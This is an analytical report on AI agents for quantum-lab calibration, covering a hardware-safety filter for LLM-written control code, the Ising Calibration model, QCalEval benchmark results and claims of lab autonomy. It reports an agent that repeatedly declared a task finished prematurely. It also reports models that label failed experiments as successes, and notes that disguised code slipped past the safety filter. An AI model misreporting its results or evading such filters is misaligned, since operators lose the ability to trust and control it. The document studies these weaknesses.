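*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method, developed at Duke University for experiments on trapped ions, which are charged atoms held by electric fields. The agent writes complete control programs but has no direct connection to the apparatus. Every request goes through a filter, which forwards it only if it comes with an authorization token. An automatically issued token works once, and only for a request with exactly the approved contents.

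To issue a token automatically, the filter first searches the program for forbidden functions. It then runs the program in a simulator, which lists every hardware operation the program would perform, including frequencies, voltages and switching pulses. If any operation exceeds the limits the operator has set for that device, the filter blocks the program. If the program uses a device or function without configured limits, the filter blocks the program and refers it to a person. No language model takes part in the approval, and a permanent log records each decision.

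A person must always approve some actions, such as those that could cause irreversible damage and those on instruments outside the simulator. The agent cannot operate the most hazardous equipment. The filter rejects any program that operates the oxygen valve, and the agent has no interface to the oven that supplies atoms to the trap.

The filter checks whether the hardware can safely carry out a program, but not whether the experiment makes sense. It also simulates only one possible course of events, in which the light detector always reports a count of zero. If a program's later commands depend on the count, some of them could go unchecked, so the filter is meant to detect and reject such programs. This restriction matters little for an ordinary sweep, in which all the settings are fixed before the first reading. A sweep of Barrier voltages on a helium chip would also have its settings fixed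 in advance.

The team tested the system with an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which built five calibration stages for a calcium ion trapped next to a molecular ion. The agent cooled the ion, found the frequency of the transition used as a qubit, cooled the ions' shared motion further, drove the qubit between its two states, and measured how long a combination of the states lasted. Each stage began with a short prompt, and the operator supplied details such as laser alignment and magnetic field strength where needed.

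Only the second cooling stage needed further advice. The operator told the agent to take more data, use a stricter test of fit quality and shorten the sequence, which the agent cut from 80 to 19 milliseconds. The final measurement gave a coherence time of 904 microseconds.

In a separate test, the filter also approved all 631 realistic calibration programs. If future programs resemble these, the share of legitimate programs it wrongly rejects should be below about 0.5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Some deliberate attacks got past the filter, mostly by disguising code, so the system protects better against honest mistakes than against evasion.

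### Fixed routines or an agent

Conductor promotes autonomous laboratories but argues that calibration should start "with defined routines, not agents". Experts write these routines in advance. *Calibration Graphs*, documentation for the general-purpose calibration framework QUAlibrate, represents a routine as a graph whose nodes are measurements and whose connections set their order. Each node checks its result, which determines what runs next.

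Conductor Quantum's *Health Check* describes the company's routine for new semiconductor chips, which runs four tests in order. The first measures background noise, so that a real signal can be told apart from it in the later ones. The second looks for current leaking from each electrode. The third raises all the control voltages together until the chip starts to conduct, and the fourth finds the cutoff voltage of each electrode separately. In the sample settings, the leakage test uses a threshold of 50 megaohms and the later sweeps move in steps of 10 millivolts. When a test fails, the operator knows which one and by how much. The same data also always produce the same verdict, whereas a language model's verdict could vary.

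Conductor argues that algorithms should handle the known steps in the graph and agents should handle problems outside it. A routine can't find a better order for its own steps, and a failed step may not show whether the routine was badly designed or the device is broken. An agent placed above the routines could compare many runs, investigate the cause and propose changes to the graph.

A fixed routine can also adapt to its results. *What is Boulder Opal?*, a guide to calibration software from another company, Q-CTRL, describes a routine that narrows its scan to refine the estimate when it finds a possible signal. If it finds nothing, it changes the drive power and tries again. Such routines fail in situations their programmers did not foresee, but programmers can plan for many situations.

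### A two-step test of the argument

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the pinch-off threshold on an electron-on-helium chip. The routine first checks the Reservoir for electrons. If the signal is too small, the routine fires the filament and checks again, up to three times. It then loads a packet into the sensor and sweeps the Barrier voltage to find the point where the signal falls to nearly zero. If the signal never falls, the routine widens the range once and then stops.

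On a healthy chip, the routine needs no help. An agent could run the same two steps, but each decision would take extra time and give it a chance to make a mistake. As a hypothetical example, if an agent decided correctly 98 percent of the time at each step, it would mishandle about 40 chips in 1,000. If the routine ran first and stopped on 50 of those 1,000, an agent that handled only the 50 would mishandle about two at the same error rate, or about ten if these harder cases made it wrong five times as often. It therefore makes sense for Conductor to run the routine first and use the agent only when the routine stops. The April experiment was also mostly a job for a routine, since physicists have known the steps of a Sommer-Tanner measurement for decades.

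The agent becomes useful when step one finds electrons but the curve in step two rises instead of falling. The routine checks only for a fall, so it widens the range, finds none and stops. An agent could recognize the rise as a possible sign of uncancelled crosstalk, correct the crosstalk and repeat the sweep. An expert could have written that branch into the routine, and can add it once the agent has found the problem, so that the routine can handle the same fault on the next chip without an agent.

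Running the routine before the agent works only if the routine detects its own failures. If a timing slip in the cancelling voltage created a false drop in the signal, the routine could classify it as pinch-off and never call the agent. To catch this, the laboratory would have to repeat some successful sweeps with an empty sensor or have the agent review results that passed.

There is also evidence that agents handle the unknown less well than Conductor claims in its slogan. In a harder task, Wang and colleagues had their agent cancel magnetic noise from the 60-hertz power supply. The agent first adjusted the strength and timing of one correcting waveform, which helped, but progress stalled because the noise contained several frequencies that each needed a separate correction. The agent repeatedly declared that it had finished, and the operator had to redirect it. With that help, the system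 eventually extended the qubit's coherence, which had collapsed at about 180 microseconds, to nearly 1.5 milliseconds.

When the researchers later asked the same model the separate technical questions in a fresh session, it answered them correctly. They concluded that it had the necessary knowledge but did not recognize when to abandon its approach. This was a single campaign. As a partial remedy, the researchers suggest software that detects a poor fit and automatically prompts the model to question its method, or restarts it with a clean history.

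*Agent calibration*, the documentation for an experimental feature of the open-source calibration software QDash, describes a more tightly controlled combination. Before a session, the operator approves the qubits, the allowed measurements, the range of each setting, a minimum quality for the results and a maximum number of actions. The agent may choose the next step from an approved list, but fixed checks determine whether a result is accepted, and the agent may never substitute its own numbers. If it chooses a step outside the list, the software stops and calls for a person.

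## How the Ising model reads a measurement plot, and how often it is wrong

An agent that misreads a plot will probably choose the wrong next measurement, even if its tools work well. In the April experiment, Ising Calibration almost certainly did at least part of the reading. Results from QCalEval, the benchmark that EeroQ and Conductor staff helped create, show fairly precisely how often version 1 of the model misreads plots from quantum experiments in general. They provide much less information about how often it misreads plots from electrons on helium.

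### How Nvidia built the model

Nvidia built the model by further training (fine-tuning) Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on calibration plots. Nvidia's official model description, *ising-calibration-1-35b-a3b* (2026), lists about 35 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The network has 256 groups of parameters, called experts, and selects eight of them for each token, the fragment of text that the model processes at one time. Only about 3 billion parameters are active for each token, so the model takes much less computation to run than its full size suggests.

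A vision encoder first converts the image of the plot into lists of numbers that represent small patches of it. The language model receives these lists with the question and generates its answer one token at a time. It does not receive the measured values, so any voltage it reports is an estimate from the picture, like a person's reading of a printed graph.

All the training plots were synthetic. The developers studied real data from their partners, then wrote simulators that draw plots in the same format. They set each plot's properties, such as its frequency or rate of decay, so they knew the correct answers. A much larger Qwen model then rewrote the answers in the style of an expert.

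Nvidia fine-tuned the model in two phases. The first used 23,800 in-context pairs, in which the question comes with labelled example plots and the model has to relate a new plot to them. The second used 48,700 zero-shot pairs, which contain only the new plot and the question. In trials on a smaller model, this order had given the best average zero-shot score on kinds of experiment absent from the training data. Nvidia halved the learning rate for the second phase so that each training step would change the model less, to preserve what it had learned in the first.

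### The QCalEval benchmark

QCalEval has 243 samples, each with one or more plots from a single experiment. Of these samples, 186 came from simulations and 57 from real hardware. They cover 22 families of experiment: 15 on superconducting qubits, six on neutral atoms, and one, the pinch-off measurement, on electrons on helium. Most families include one kind of success and several kinds of failure, which makes 87 scenarios in all.

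The benchmark asks six questions about every sample. Nvidia publishes the scoring rules with the test scripts.

| Question | What the model has to do | How its answer earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Describe the axes and the main visible features | A program checks half of the answer, and AI judges compare the rest with a checklist |
| Outcome | Choose "expected behavior", "suboptimal parameters", "anomalous behavior" or "apparatus issue" | Exact match |
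| Reasoning | Explain what the result implies and which step should follow | AI judges look for three key points |
| Fit | Decide whether a fitted curve is reliable or unreliable, or whether the plot has no fit | Exact match |
| Extraction | Read physical values from the plot | Each value must fall within a set tolerance |
| Diagnosis | Choose a status specific to the experiment, such as "no signal" | Exact match |

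OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro serve as the judges, although both were also tested. They also drafted the answer key from experts' notes. Experts then reviewed every answer on which the two models disagreed and a random sample of the others. This could favor the two models slightly, but a program scores four of the six questions without a judge.

Every zero-shot question except the description gives the model a short explanation of the experiment and of what a successful result looks like. The diagnosis question also lists the possible statuses. An agent would need similar background for its own experiments, and someone at the laboratory would have to write it.

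### Results in April 2026

Ising Calibration 1 had the highest zero-shot average of the 18 models in the April test. The table compares it with the model Nvidia built it from and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general model.

| Zero-shot score out of 100 | Qwen3.5-35B before fine-tuning | Ising Calibration 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 86.8 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| Outcome | 39.9 | 67.1 | 57.2 |
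| Reasoning | 45.7 | 64.7 | 61.1 |
| Fit | 52.7 | 90.5 | 84.4 |
| Extraction | 57.8 | 62.5 | 71.5 |
| Diagnosis | 50.6 | 75.3 | 71.2 |
| Mean | 55.5 | 74.7 | 72.3 |

Qwen could already describe a plot well, and fine-tuning raised its score for this by only one point. Fine-tuning helped much more on questions that require knowing what the features mean. This fits Nvidia's training method, which left the vision encoder unchanged and adjusted the rest of the network. On diagnosis, Ising Calibration 1 was right about 183 of the 243 samples and wrong about 60, while Gemini was right about 173.

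Gemini scored nine points higher than the Ising model on extraction. This is a reason to extract quantities like the pinch-off threshold with software that works on the measured numbers, such as Conductor's own pinch-off model, and to use the vision-language model to judge whether the curve is sound.

In its launch post, Nvidia wrote that the model scores "3.27% better on average than Gemini 3.1 Pro". This is a relative difference. The two averages are 2.4 points apart, which is about 3.3 percent of Gemini's 72.3. Nvidia also gave leads of 9.68 percent over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 14.5 percent over GPT-5.4. The published scores for those models, 67.8 and 64.6, give leads of 10.2 and 15.6 percent, so Nvidia presumably used slightly different scores in the post. None of these percentages means that the model reads that many more plots correctly.

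The model's lead also depends on having trained on the same kinds of plot. Nvidia trained it on synthetic plots from all 22 families in the benchmark, though not on the benchmark images themselves. The general models had no such training, as far as anyone outside their developers knows. The trial on the smaller, 9-billion-parameter model is more relevant to a laboratory with an unusual experiment, because the developers trained that model on nine families and tested it on the others. With the same order of phases, its average rose by 8.6 points, from 53.6 to 62.2, and its diagnosis score rose by 4.8. Ising Calibration 1, tested on families it had trained on, gained 19.2 and 24.7 points on the same measures. The two models differ in size and were tested on different samples, but the gap suggests that much of the benefit would disappear on a new kind of plot.

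Ising Calibration 1 scored higher than Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 on the diagnosis question without labelled examples, but lower than both with them. In the in-context version of the question, the prompt includes one labelled plot for each scenario in the family, followed by a new plot to diagnose. Gemini's score rose from 71.2 to 89.8 with these examples, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 60.5 to 89.4. Ising Calibration 1's score fell from 75.3 to 42.4, so it was wrong about 136 of the 236 samples.

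Ising inherited this weakness from Qwen, whose diagnosis score fell from 50.6 to 33.9 when it was given examples. A further test on four families varied the number of examples. Qwen3.5-35B's score rose from 23.8 to 46.6 with one example but fell to 19.6 with five, while Gemini's rose from 44.4 to 84.7. Five examples are therefore not too many for the task itself. The Qwen models apparently have trouble relating several labelled pictures to a new one, and training Ising on 23,800 questions of this kind did not fix this.

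Most laboratories that have run an experiment before can supply a few labelled plots as examples. In April, such a laboratory would have made far fewer diagnostic errors with Gemini and those examples than with Ising in either mode. But Ising was an open model, so a laboratory could use it without sending unpublished data to another company.

### The plots from electrons on helium

The 15 pinch-off samples, in which a good curve falls until the signal disappears, are the part of QCalEval closest to the April experiment. The benchmark's creators published diagnosis scores for each family, but only for four general models:

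| Model, zero-shot | Pinch-off diagnosis score | Correct out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.3 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0 | 6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.3 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 66.7 | 10 |

The table of families has no pinch-off score for Ising Calibration 1. The best available clue is Qwen's score of 10 out of 15, since Ising is a fine-tuned version of the same model. Ising would probably score somewhat higher because its training included synthetic pinch-off plots, but fine-tuning may not have helped every family equally.

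Fifteen samples are also too few for a precise estimate. If a model gets 11 of 15 right, its long-run accuracy on similar plots could plausibly be between about 48 and 89 percent. Even the difference between Gemini's 11 correct answers and GPT-5.4's 6 could be due in large part to chance.

The general models had a more consistent problem with the outcome question, which has four broad labels. Every general model scored below 10 percent on the same 24 of the 87 scenarios, and all 24 were failure scenarios. Two of them were pinch-off scenarios. One is a noisy trace with no transition, and the other, judging from its label, is a trace that settles at a positive value when it should fall to zero.

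On an EeroQ chip, a noisy trace with no transition could mean that the sensor held no electrons, and a signal that stays well above zero could be uncancelled crosstalk. If a model accepted either curve as normal, the agent could record a successful trapping run when nothing had been trapped.

The diagnosis question lists the statuses that apply to pinch-off, and the general models did better on it than expected from these results. A laboratory can therefore describe each known fault in the prompt, so the model does not have to choose among four general labels.

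### A bias towards reporting success

The models' mistakes are mostly too favorable to the experiment. Across all the models, 60.7 percent of the samples that should have been labeled "suboptimal parameters" were labeled "expected behavior". The benchmark's creators separately reviewed the wrong diagnoses and found that 85 percent of them reported success when the experiment had failed.

One such case comes from calibrating DRAG, a correction to the shape of a control pulse that helps keep a qubit within its two working states. The experimenter varies the correction, plots two sets of results and fits a line to each. The best setting is where the lines cross. In this sample the points are widely scattered and both lines are nearly flat. The lines cross only because two lines with slightly different slopes must cross somewhere.

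GPT-5.4 described the plot mostly correctly and labelled the fit unreliable. But when asked for the best setting, it returned −0.0117, a number extracted from noise. It also diagnosed the run as a success, on the grounds that the lines "clearly cross", when the correct diagnosis was no signal. A laboratory that accepted the answer would have adjusted its control pulses using a meaningless number, and might have discovered the error only in a later experiment.

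The contradiction is partly due to the test's scripts, which send each question as a separate request. GPT-5.4 therefore did not have its own assessment of the fit when it extracted the number. An agent can ask about the fit first and stop if the answer is "unreliable", which would have prevented this mistake. Ising Calibration 1 is better suited to this procedure than GPT-5.4 because it scored 90.5 on the fit question, while GPT-5.4 scored 54.7.

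Asking about the fit first would not prevent every false success. In another sample, the measurements are clean but the fitted curves miss their most important features, and GPT-5.4 labelled the fit reliable. A third sample comes from a readout test, which checks whether the instruments can distinguish a qubit's two states. The results fall into two clusters, and a pulse that flips the qubit should move most of them from one cluster to the other. The split was similar with and without the pulse, 80 to 20 in one case and 76 to 24 in the other, so the pulse had done almost nothing. GPT-5.4 reported success because the plot showed two clusters. It correctly labelled the fit unreliable, but gave the overlap between the clusters as the reason and missed the failed pulse.

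Numerical checks can catch some of these errors. *Vibe Calibration* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for superconducting qubits that stores a new setting only if the fitted curve accounts for more than 90 percent of the variation in the data and the signal exceeds the noise by at least 10 decibels, a factor of ten in power. Nearly flat lines through scattered points account for almost none of the variation, so this rule would have rejected the DRAG result. A similar rule for pinch-off could require the signal to fall by several times the noise and end close to zero, which would reject both helium failures that the general models missed.

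This bias makes an agent's report of success weaker evidence, even when the success is real. Suppose that half of a laboratory's plots come from good runs and half from runs with suboptimal settings, and that a model labels every good run as expected but also gives that label to 60.7 percent of the others. Only about 62 percent of the plots labeled as expected would come from good runs. Ising Calibration 1 probably does better, since it scored ten points above the best general model on the outcome question, but about a third of its answers on that question were still wrong.

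### Ten readings in a row

Calibrating even one qubit takes dozens of experiments, so small error rates add up. If a model diagnoses each plot correctly 75.3 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it reads ten plots correctly in a row is

0.753¹⁰ ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percent. To get through ten plots without a mistake nine times out of ten, the model would have to be right about 99 percent of the time on each.

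This calculation is only an illustration, mainly because QCalEval contains more failures than most laboratories would see in routine work. The extra failures are deliberate, since detecting failures is the most useful thing such a model can do. But a model that tends to report success will do worse on this test than on a device that mostly works.

A hypothetical model that recognizes every good run and half of the bad ones would read 75 of 100 plots correctly on a chip where 50 runs fail, which is close to Ising's score. On a chip where only ten of 100 runs fail, the same model would read 95 correctly. Its chance of reading ten plots in a row correctly would rise from about 6 percent to about 60 percent, even though it would still miss half of the failures. The share of failures a model misses is therefore more useful to a laboratory than its overall accuracy.

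Real errors are also correlated. If a model misreads one plot from a noisy sensor, it will probably misread the next one too, so repeating the measurement may only repeat the mistake. A different measurement, such as checking the reservoir for electrons, gives the agent a better chance of catching the mistake. Wrongly rejecting a good curve does little harm, because the agent loses only the time it takes to measure again. Accepting a bad curve can be worse, because the agent may base all its later steps on it.

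### A benchmark from an underground laboratory

QCalEval has only 2 to 21 samples of each kind. A laboratory needs a larger set from its own devices to learn how well a model reads their plots. Northwestern University and Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, have begun building one from measurements at NEXUS, a facility 107 meters underground. Researchers there monitored several superconducting qubits for a month and recorded charge jumps, which are sudden changes in the electric charge near a qubit.

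Each scan produces a pattern of stripes, in which a jump appears as an abrupt shift. The task suits a vision-language model because the information is in the shape of the whole image. The model has to describe the scan, classify the outcome, interpret the physics, and assess the quality of the data. It must also count and locate the jumps and decide whether the qubit's surroundings stayed stable during the scan. Scans without jumps were rare in the real data, so a model could have scored well by reporting a jump every time. The team added synthetic scans without jumps to prevent this.

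The university says its team validated Ising Calibration's ability to find jumps and to separate clean scans from the rest, but its announcement includes no scores. QCalEval contains 12 Ramsey charge tomography samples, which appear to draw on the same work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B each diagnosed nine of them correctly, and Qwen3.5-35B diagnosed eight. Grace Bratrud, the graduate student who leads the NEXUS experiment, hopes the model will eventually identify jumps while a measurement is running. Researchers could then watch a neighboring qubit for other disturbances at the same moment.

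### Ising Calibration 1.5

Nvidia (2026) released a preview of version 1.5 on July 20. This version uses Gemma 4 31B instead of Qwen. Gemma is an open model from Google that had done well in the April test when given examples. According to Nvidia's *Ising Calibration 1.5 31B BF16*, version 1.5 has about 31 billion parameters, and its training set has the same composition as before, with 23,800 in-context and 48,700 zero-shot entries.

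The zero-shot average barely changed, at 74.5 against 74.7 for version 1. Diagnosis improved slightly, from 75.3 to 76.5, and extraction by almost six points, while the fit score fell from 90.5 to 86.4. The large improvement is in the in-context scores:

| In-context score out of 100 | Reasoning | Extraction | Diagnosis | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ising Calibration 1 | 31.2 | 59.8 | 42.4 | 44.5 |
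| Ising Calibration 1.5 | 71.7 | 85.0 | 86.9 | 81.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B before fine-tuning | 80.6 | 76.9 | 86.0 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.3 | 84.5 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.7 | 81.3 | 89.4 | 85.1 |

Nvidia describes version 1.5 as 86.68 percent better than its predecessor when given examples. This figure is also relative to the earlier score. In the published numbers, the average rose by about 37 points, or 83 percent of the earlier score, which is close to Nvidia's figure.

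Almost all of this improvement came from the change of model, since Gemma has the same in-context average without any fine-tuning. With examples, fine-tuning raised correct diagnoses only from 203 to 205 out of 236, and it improved extraction by eight points but lowered reasoning by nine. Without examples, fine-tuning helped more, raising Gemma's correct diagnoses from 151 to 186 out of 243. A laboratory with labelled plots to use as examples could therefore use ordinary Gemma with little loss, while one starting on a new device has more reason to choose Ising.

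With examples, version 1.5 would read ten independent plots without an error about 25 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for version 1 without examples. The same caution about a test full of failures applies to these figures.

Nvidia notes that the new model is 11.4 percent smaller, so it needs less memory. But it probably needs more computation, because Gemma uses all 31 billion parameters for every token, about ten times as many as version 1 uses. A compressed edition runs on a single graphics processor, with what Nvidia calls a small loss of accuracy.

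Nvidia also calls version 1.5 comparable with leading closed models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. But the model's official description compares it only with Gemma, and the scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 date from April 2026. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so those scores probably understate what a general model can now do. Nvidia's scripts work with any model that has a compatible interface, so a laboratory can test the current ones itself. Adding some of its own unpublished plots would make the test more reliable, because the benchmark has been public since April and newer models may have trained on its answers.

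Nvidia advises that experts validate the outputs of both versions of the model before anyone acts on them. An agent that uses those outputs to choose its next measurement acts within seconds or minutes, probably before an expert has looked at the plot.

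## How much the agent did without human help

EeroQ and Conductor have not said whether an expert checked any plots during the April run. Conductor Quantum writes in its blog post that the agent worked "without human intervention", but it applies the phrase only to moving the electrons, measuring their signal and plotting the data. An experiment on a cold chip also requires choosing the question, mounting and cooling the chip, writing software for the instruments and noticing when something goes wrong.

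The table lists nine such tasks and the wording that assigns each one. It draws on the April 14 press release and Conductor Quantum's May 9 blog post.

| Task | Who did it | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | People | EeroQ describes "a simple, plain English prompt". Conductor Quantum writes of autonomous labs in general that "The human defines the objective." |
| Designing the protocol | People devised the method. The companies are silent on who worked out the steps for this chip. | The agent "was able to execute" a Sommer-Tanner protocol, a method from 1971. |
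| Preparing the cryostat and chip | Silent, though people must have done the manual work | Neither company mentions mounting or cooling the chip, adding helium or firing the filament. |
| Writing the tools | People, at least for the most part | The teams connected Ising to the experiment "using Conductor's quantum AI toolkit". They do not mention the agent writing code. |
| Setting voltages | Agent | "the agent controlled voltages applied to electrodes on the chip" |
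| Choosing sweep values | Unclear | "the setup ran multiple iterations of the experiment across different parameters" |
| Judging success | Agent | The signal "allowed the agent to determine the success of electron trapping". |
| Finding faults | Silent about this run | Future labs "will have the ability to both run and debug experiments". |
| Deciding when to stop | Silent about this run | In an autonomous lab, the agent "decides what to do next". |

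The companies clearly credit the agent with two of the nine tasks, setting the voltages and judging success, and with plotting the data. People supplied the goal, the method and most or all of the tools. The companies don't discuss preparation, but this matters little because a language model wouldn't be expected to install a chip in a cryostat. In *Conductor Quantum Is Using AI to Help Quantum Computers Scale*, an interview by mHUB, a shared facility for hardware startups, Conductor's chief executive Brandon Severin describes flying in to use a cryogenic setup that was already prepared.

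EeroQ writes in the press release that "engineers worked to move" the electrons in this protocol, which taken literally means that people did it. The phrase is more likely a loose description of the protocol's purpose, because Conductor states plainly that the agent controlled the voltages. It could also mean that engineers had already got the protocol working by hand, which would be normal practice before letting software control a chip.

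The choice of sweep values is the most important of the unclear entries. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, counts laboratory automation as a self-driving laboratory only when the selection of experiments and the interpretation of results form a closed loop. In April, a closed loop would mean that the agent's verdict on one run affected the settings of the next. Two invented prompts, both in plain English, would each produce several runs with different parameters but give the agent different amounts of choice. "Repeat the Barrier sweep at Confinement voltages of −7, −8 and −9 volts" leaves the agent no settings to choose, while "find settings that trap electrons reliably" leaves it nearly all of them.

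### Conductor's three levels

Conductor Quantum sorts quantum laboratories into three levels. In a scripted lab, which it considers the most common kind, a researcher designs the experiment, writes and runs the code, and interprets the results by hand. In an automated lab, software handles calibration and data analysis, following a workflow that experts designed. In an autonomous lab, the agent "designs experiments, runs them, interprets data, debugs failures, and iterates". Conductor places the April demonstration at the third level.

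The table supports only part of that definition. The agent ran the experiment and interpreted the data, at least enough to decide whether trapping had worked. It also repeated the experiment, but may have been following a list. Its part in the design was at most to choose the settings, and perhaps arrange the steps, for a method more than fifty years old. The companies don't describe any failure that it debugged. The demonstration is therefore well past the scripted level, but may or may not be past the automated one.

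The absence of a researcher does not by itself establish how much the agent did, as an earlier Conductor project shows. Conductor Quantum's *Conducting 64 devices*, published six days before the EeroQ announcement, reports that the company tuned 128 double quantum dots on a silicon chip, also "without a researcher at the controls". The software first checks that each device works. It then divides the range of possible voltages into a grid and examines the squares in up to three stages, using a machine learning model to assess the data at each stage. A square that fails the first stage takes 128 measurements, and one that reaches the third takes more than 2,000. The software gives priority to squares near earlier successes.

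Experts designed this search algorithm, so it belongs at the automated level. Yet it works alone, judges its own data and uses the results to choose the next measurement. Since an automated system can do all this, an autonomous lab must differ in who makes the plan and in what happens when the plan fails.

### A published scale for laboratory autonomy

Hung, Yager and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery*, offer a more detailed scale, which they based on a survey of 102 researchers. It runs from L0, no automation, to L5, full autonomy, and considers five kinds of work:

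- process execution, the physical performance of the experiment
- data analysis, meaning standard calculations that need no knowledge of the context
- data interpretation, which does need such knowledge
- decision-making about the next step
- communication, the passing of information between all the others.

A laboratory has to meet a minimum in every category to reach a given level, so its weakest category determines its level. For example, a battery laboratory in which software does all the analysis, interpretation and decision-making is only L2, because people have to load the cells, start and stop the cycling, and decide when the experiment is complete. An automated test stand reaches L3 because it completes an entire workflow, although people refill its electrolytes.

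The April run rates L2 or L3 on this scale. Once the chip was ready, the setup ran the measurements, plotted the data, interpreted the signal and passed information from prompt to hardware and back. Decision-making is the uncertain category. If the agent chose its own settings and decided when to stop, the run resembles the test stand, with people preparing the helium instead of refilling electrolytes. If people fixed the settings in advance or ended the session, it is closer to the battery laboratory. L3 would be higher than most discovery laboratories in 2024, which Hung and colleagues placed between L0 and L2.

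The answer also depends on how much of the work counts as the experiment. Hung and colleagues' scale can rate either a whole research program or one small process within it, so a setup could rate L3 for detecting electrons and much lower for the whole process from packaging the chip to reporting a conclusion. Conductor's phrase "autonomous quantum lab" suggests the larger scope, and the blog post extends it to ordering parts and booking refrigerator time, but the demonstration covered only one small process.

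Other scales put more weight on recovering from problems. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) uses five levels and reserves the fourth for platforms that design, execute and analyse experiments with minimal human help. It treats fault detection and recovery as necessary for further progress. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) defines levels so that not every natural-language interface counts as an autonomous laboratory. The criteria are authority to act, feedback, recovery and constraints. The April agent had authority to act and received some feedback from its measurements. The companies do not describe any recovery or the limits within which the agent worked.

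### The debugging claim

The press release's sentence about running and debugging describes the labs of the future. The companies' account of the demonstration itself covers running, sweeping, recording and judging, but mentions no fault or repair. Some coverage missed this distinction, including Quantum Zeitgeist's *EeroQ & NVIDIA Accelerate Quantum Experiments*, which describes the collaboration as already "enabling experiments to run and debug independently". Conductor's blog post encourages this reading by assigning the demonstration to a level whose definition includes debugging failures.

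The companies' claim that the agent can debug experiments has some support. Judging whether trapping worked means detecting one kind of failure, and an agent that saw a failed attempt, changed a voltage and tried again would have debugged the experiment in the everyday sense. The agent probably had what it needed to do this. According to Conductor Quantum's documentation, Ising Calibration's assessment of a plot includes "what to do next", so the agent could have had a suggested remedy after every sweep. It may also be able to debug even if it didn't need to during the demonstration. And Conductor's staff, unlike outside readers, know what the agent did.

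However, Conductor's own description of debugging is more demanding than this. It writes that when a routine fails, an agent "does not just retry" but works out whether the routine or the hardware is to blame. On a helium chip, the agent would first have to recognize the failure, despite the models' bias towards reporting success, and then choose a further measurement to identify the cause of a flat line. Nobody has seen this ability in use, so it is a weak basis for placing the system at a level. The published account supports only the weaker claim that labs like this one may debug experiments later.

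For comparison, *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes a specific case of debugging in enough detail to follow each step. AI agents were testing a theoretical prediction about quantum spins in diamond, and the first experiment agreed with it. Repeated reference measurements then showed that the signal had drifted during data collection. The agents declared this favorable result inconclusive and changed the measurement protocol, but kept the original criteria for accepting a result. The revised experiment met those criteria.

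### What the companies have not published

EeroQ and Conductor have not released:

- the prompt
- the number of runs, including any that failed
- the success rate, either of the trapping or of the agent's verdicts
- the duration
- a comparison with a person or a script doing the same job
- the logs of the agent's commands, measurements and reasoning.

No video, talk or paper appears to supply any of these. Conductor's April video accompanies its work on the 64 silicon devices, and Severin cites the same work in the mHUB interview. The QCalEval paper tests models on stored plots, not a live chip. Conductor Quantum's blog lists no follow-up on the EeroQ experiment as of May 28.

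Press releases seldom contain such details, and a company may have commercial reasons to keep its prompts and tools private. But the blog post mentions "logged results", so the companies presumably have records of much of this. The prompt and the logs would be the most useful to release, because they would show the main points that the table leaves open: who chose the sweep values, whether the agent changed its approach after a bad result, and who ended the session.

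An agent may take longer than a script to run the same sweeps. Suppose a sweep has 100 points and each takes one second. Ten sweeps then take about 17 minutes, whether a person, a script or an agent runs them. If the agent spends 30 seconds processing the results after each sweep, it adds five minutes that a script would not need. The agent would have to make up for that delay by choosing better sweeps, catching errors or sparing someone the work of writing the script.

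### A test that would settle the level

A fairly small experiment could show which level the system reaches. It would start with a chip that is already cold and filled with helium, because the dispute is about the measurement, not the preparation. Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026), in *HERA*, started the same way when they tested an agent on graphene devices, and several features of their trial would carry over to EeroQ's chip.

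Each session would open with the same short prompt. In a third of the sessions, everything would work. In the others, a colleague who takes no further part would introduce a hidden but easily reversed fault, such as a mistimed cancelling voltage, a disconnected amplifier or two electrode labels swapped in the configuration file. *Self-Specializing Vision-Language Transmon Chip Calibration* (2026) includes a test of a calibration agent on planted faults, but in simulation. Some sessions should also have weak or noisy signals. The agent that OpenAI and MIT tested sometimes needed an expert's guidance with such signals, according to The Quantum Insider's *OpenAI Says AI Agents May Make Great Quantum Lab Assistants*.

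Success would depend on the fault. If a voltage were mistimed, the agent would have to correct it and repeat the sweep. The agent cannot reconnect an amplifier, so for that fault it would succeed by stopping and identifying the amplifier as the problem. The healthy sessions are needed because an agent that always blamed the hardware would otherwise seem very good at finding faults.

The sessions have to be numerous because one success is weak evidence. If p is the agent's chance of success in each independent session, setting

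pⁿ = 0.05

gives the lowest success rate that remains plausible, at 95 percent confidence, after n successes and no failures. This is 5 percent for one session, 74 percent for ten and about 90 percent for thirty. Sixty sessions of ten sweeps each, at the speed assumed above, would need about 17 hours of measurement in total, plus the agent's thinking time and the time to load electrons.

A script would be tested on the same sessions. Experts would write it beforehand, without knowing which faults to expect, and could include as many checks and branches as they liked. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes a similar comparison in chemistry, in which an agent and a scripted analysis produced the same ranking of oxidants for making a dye. The match is good evidence that the agent was right, but it also means that a script would have been enough for that part of the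 job.

"Without human intervention" needs a strict definition that counts even minor help. Gomez and colleagues count every message the operator sends after handing over control, except those that only repeat an earlier message after a service outage. On a helium chip, the count should also include physical help, such as resetting an instrument. The time the agent spends waiting for the operator should be recorded too. In one of the graphene sessions, the agent stopped over a safety concern and waited 11.4 hours for the operator's decision, which would count as only one intervention.

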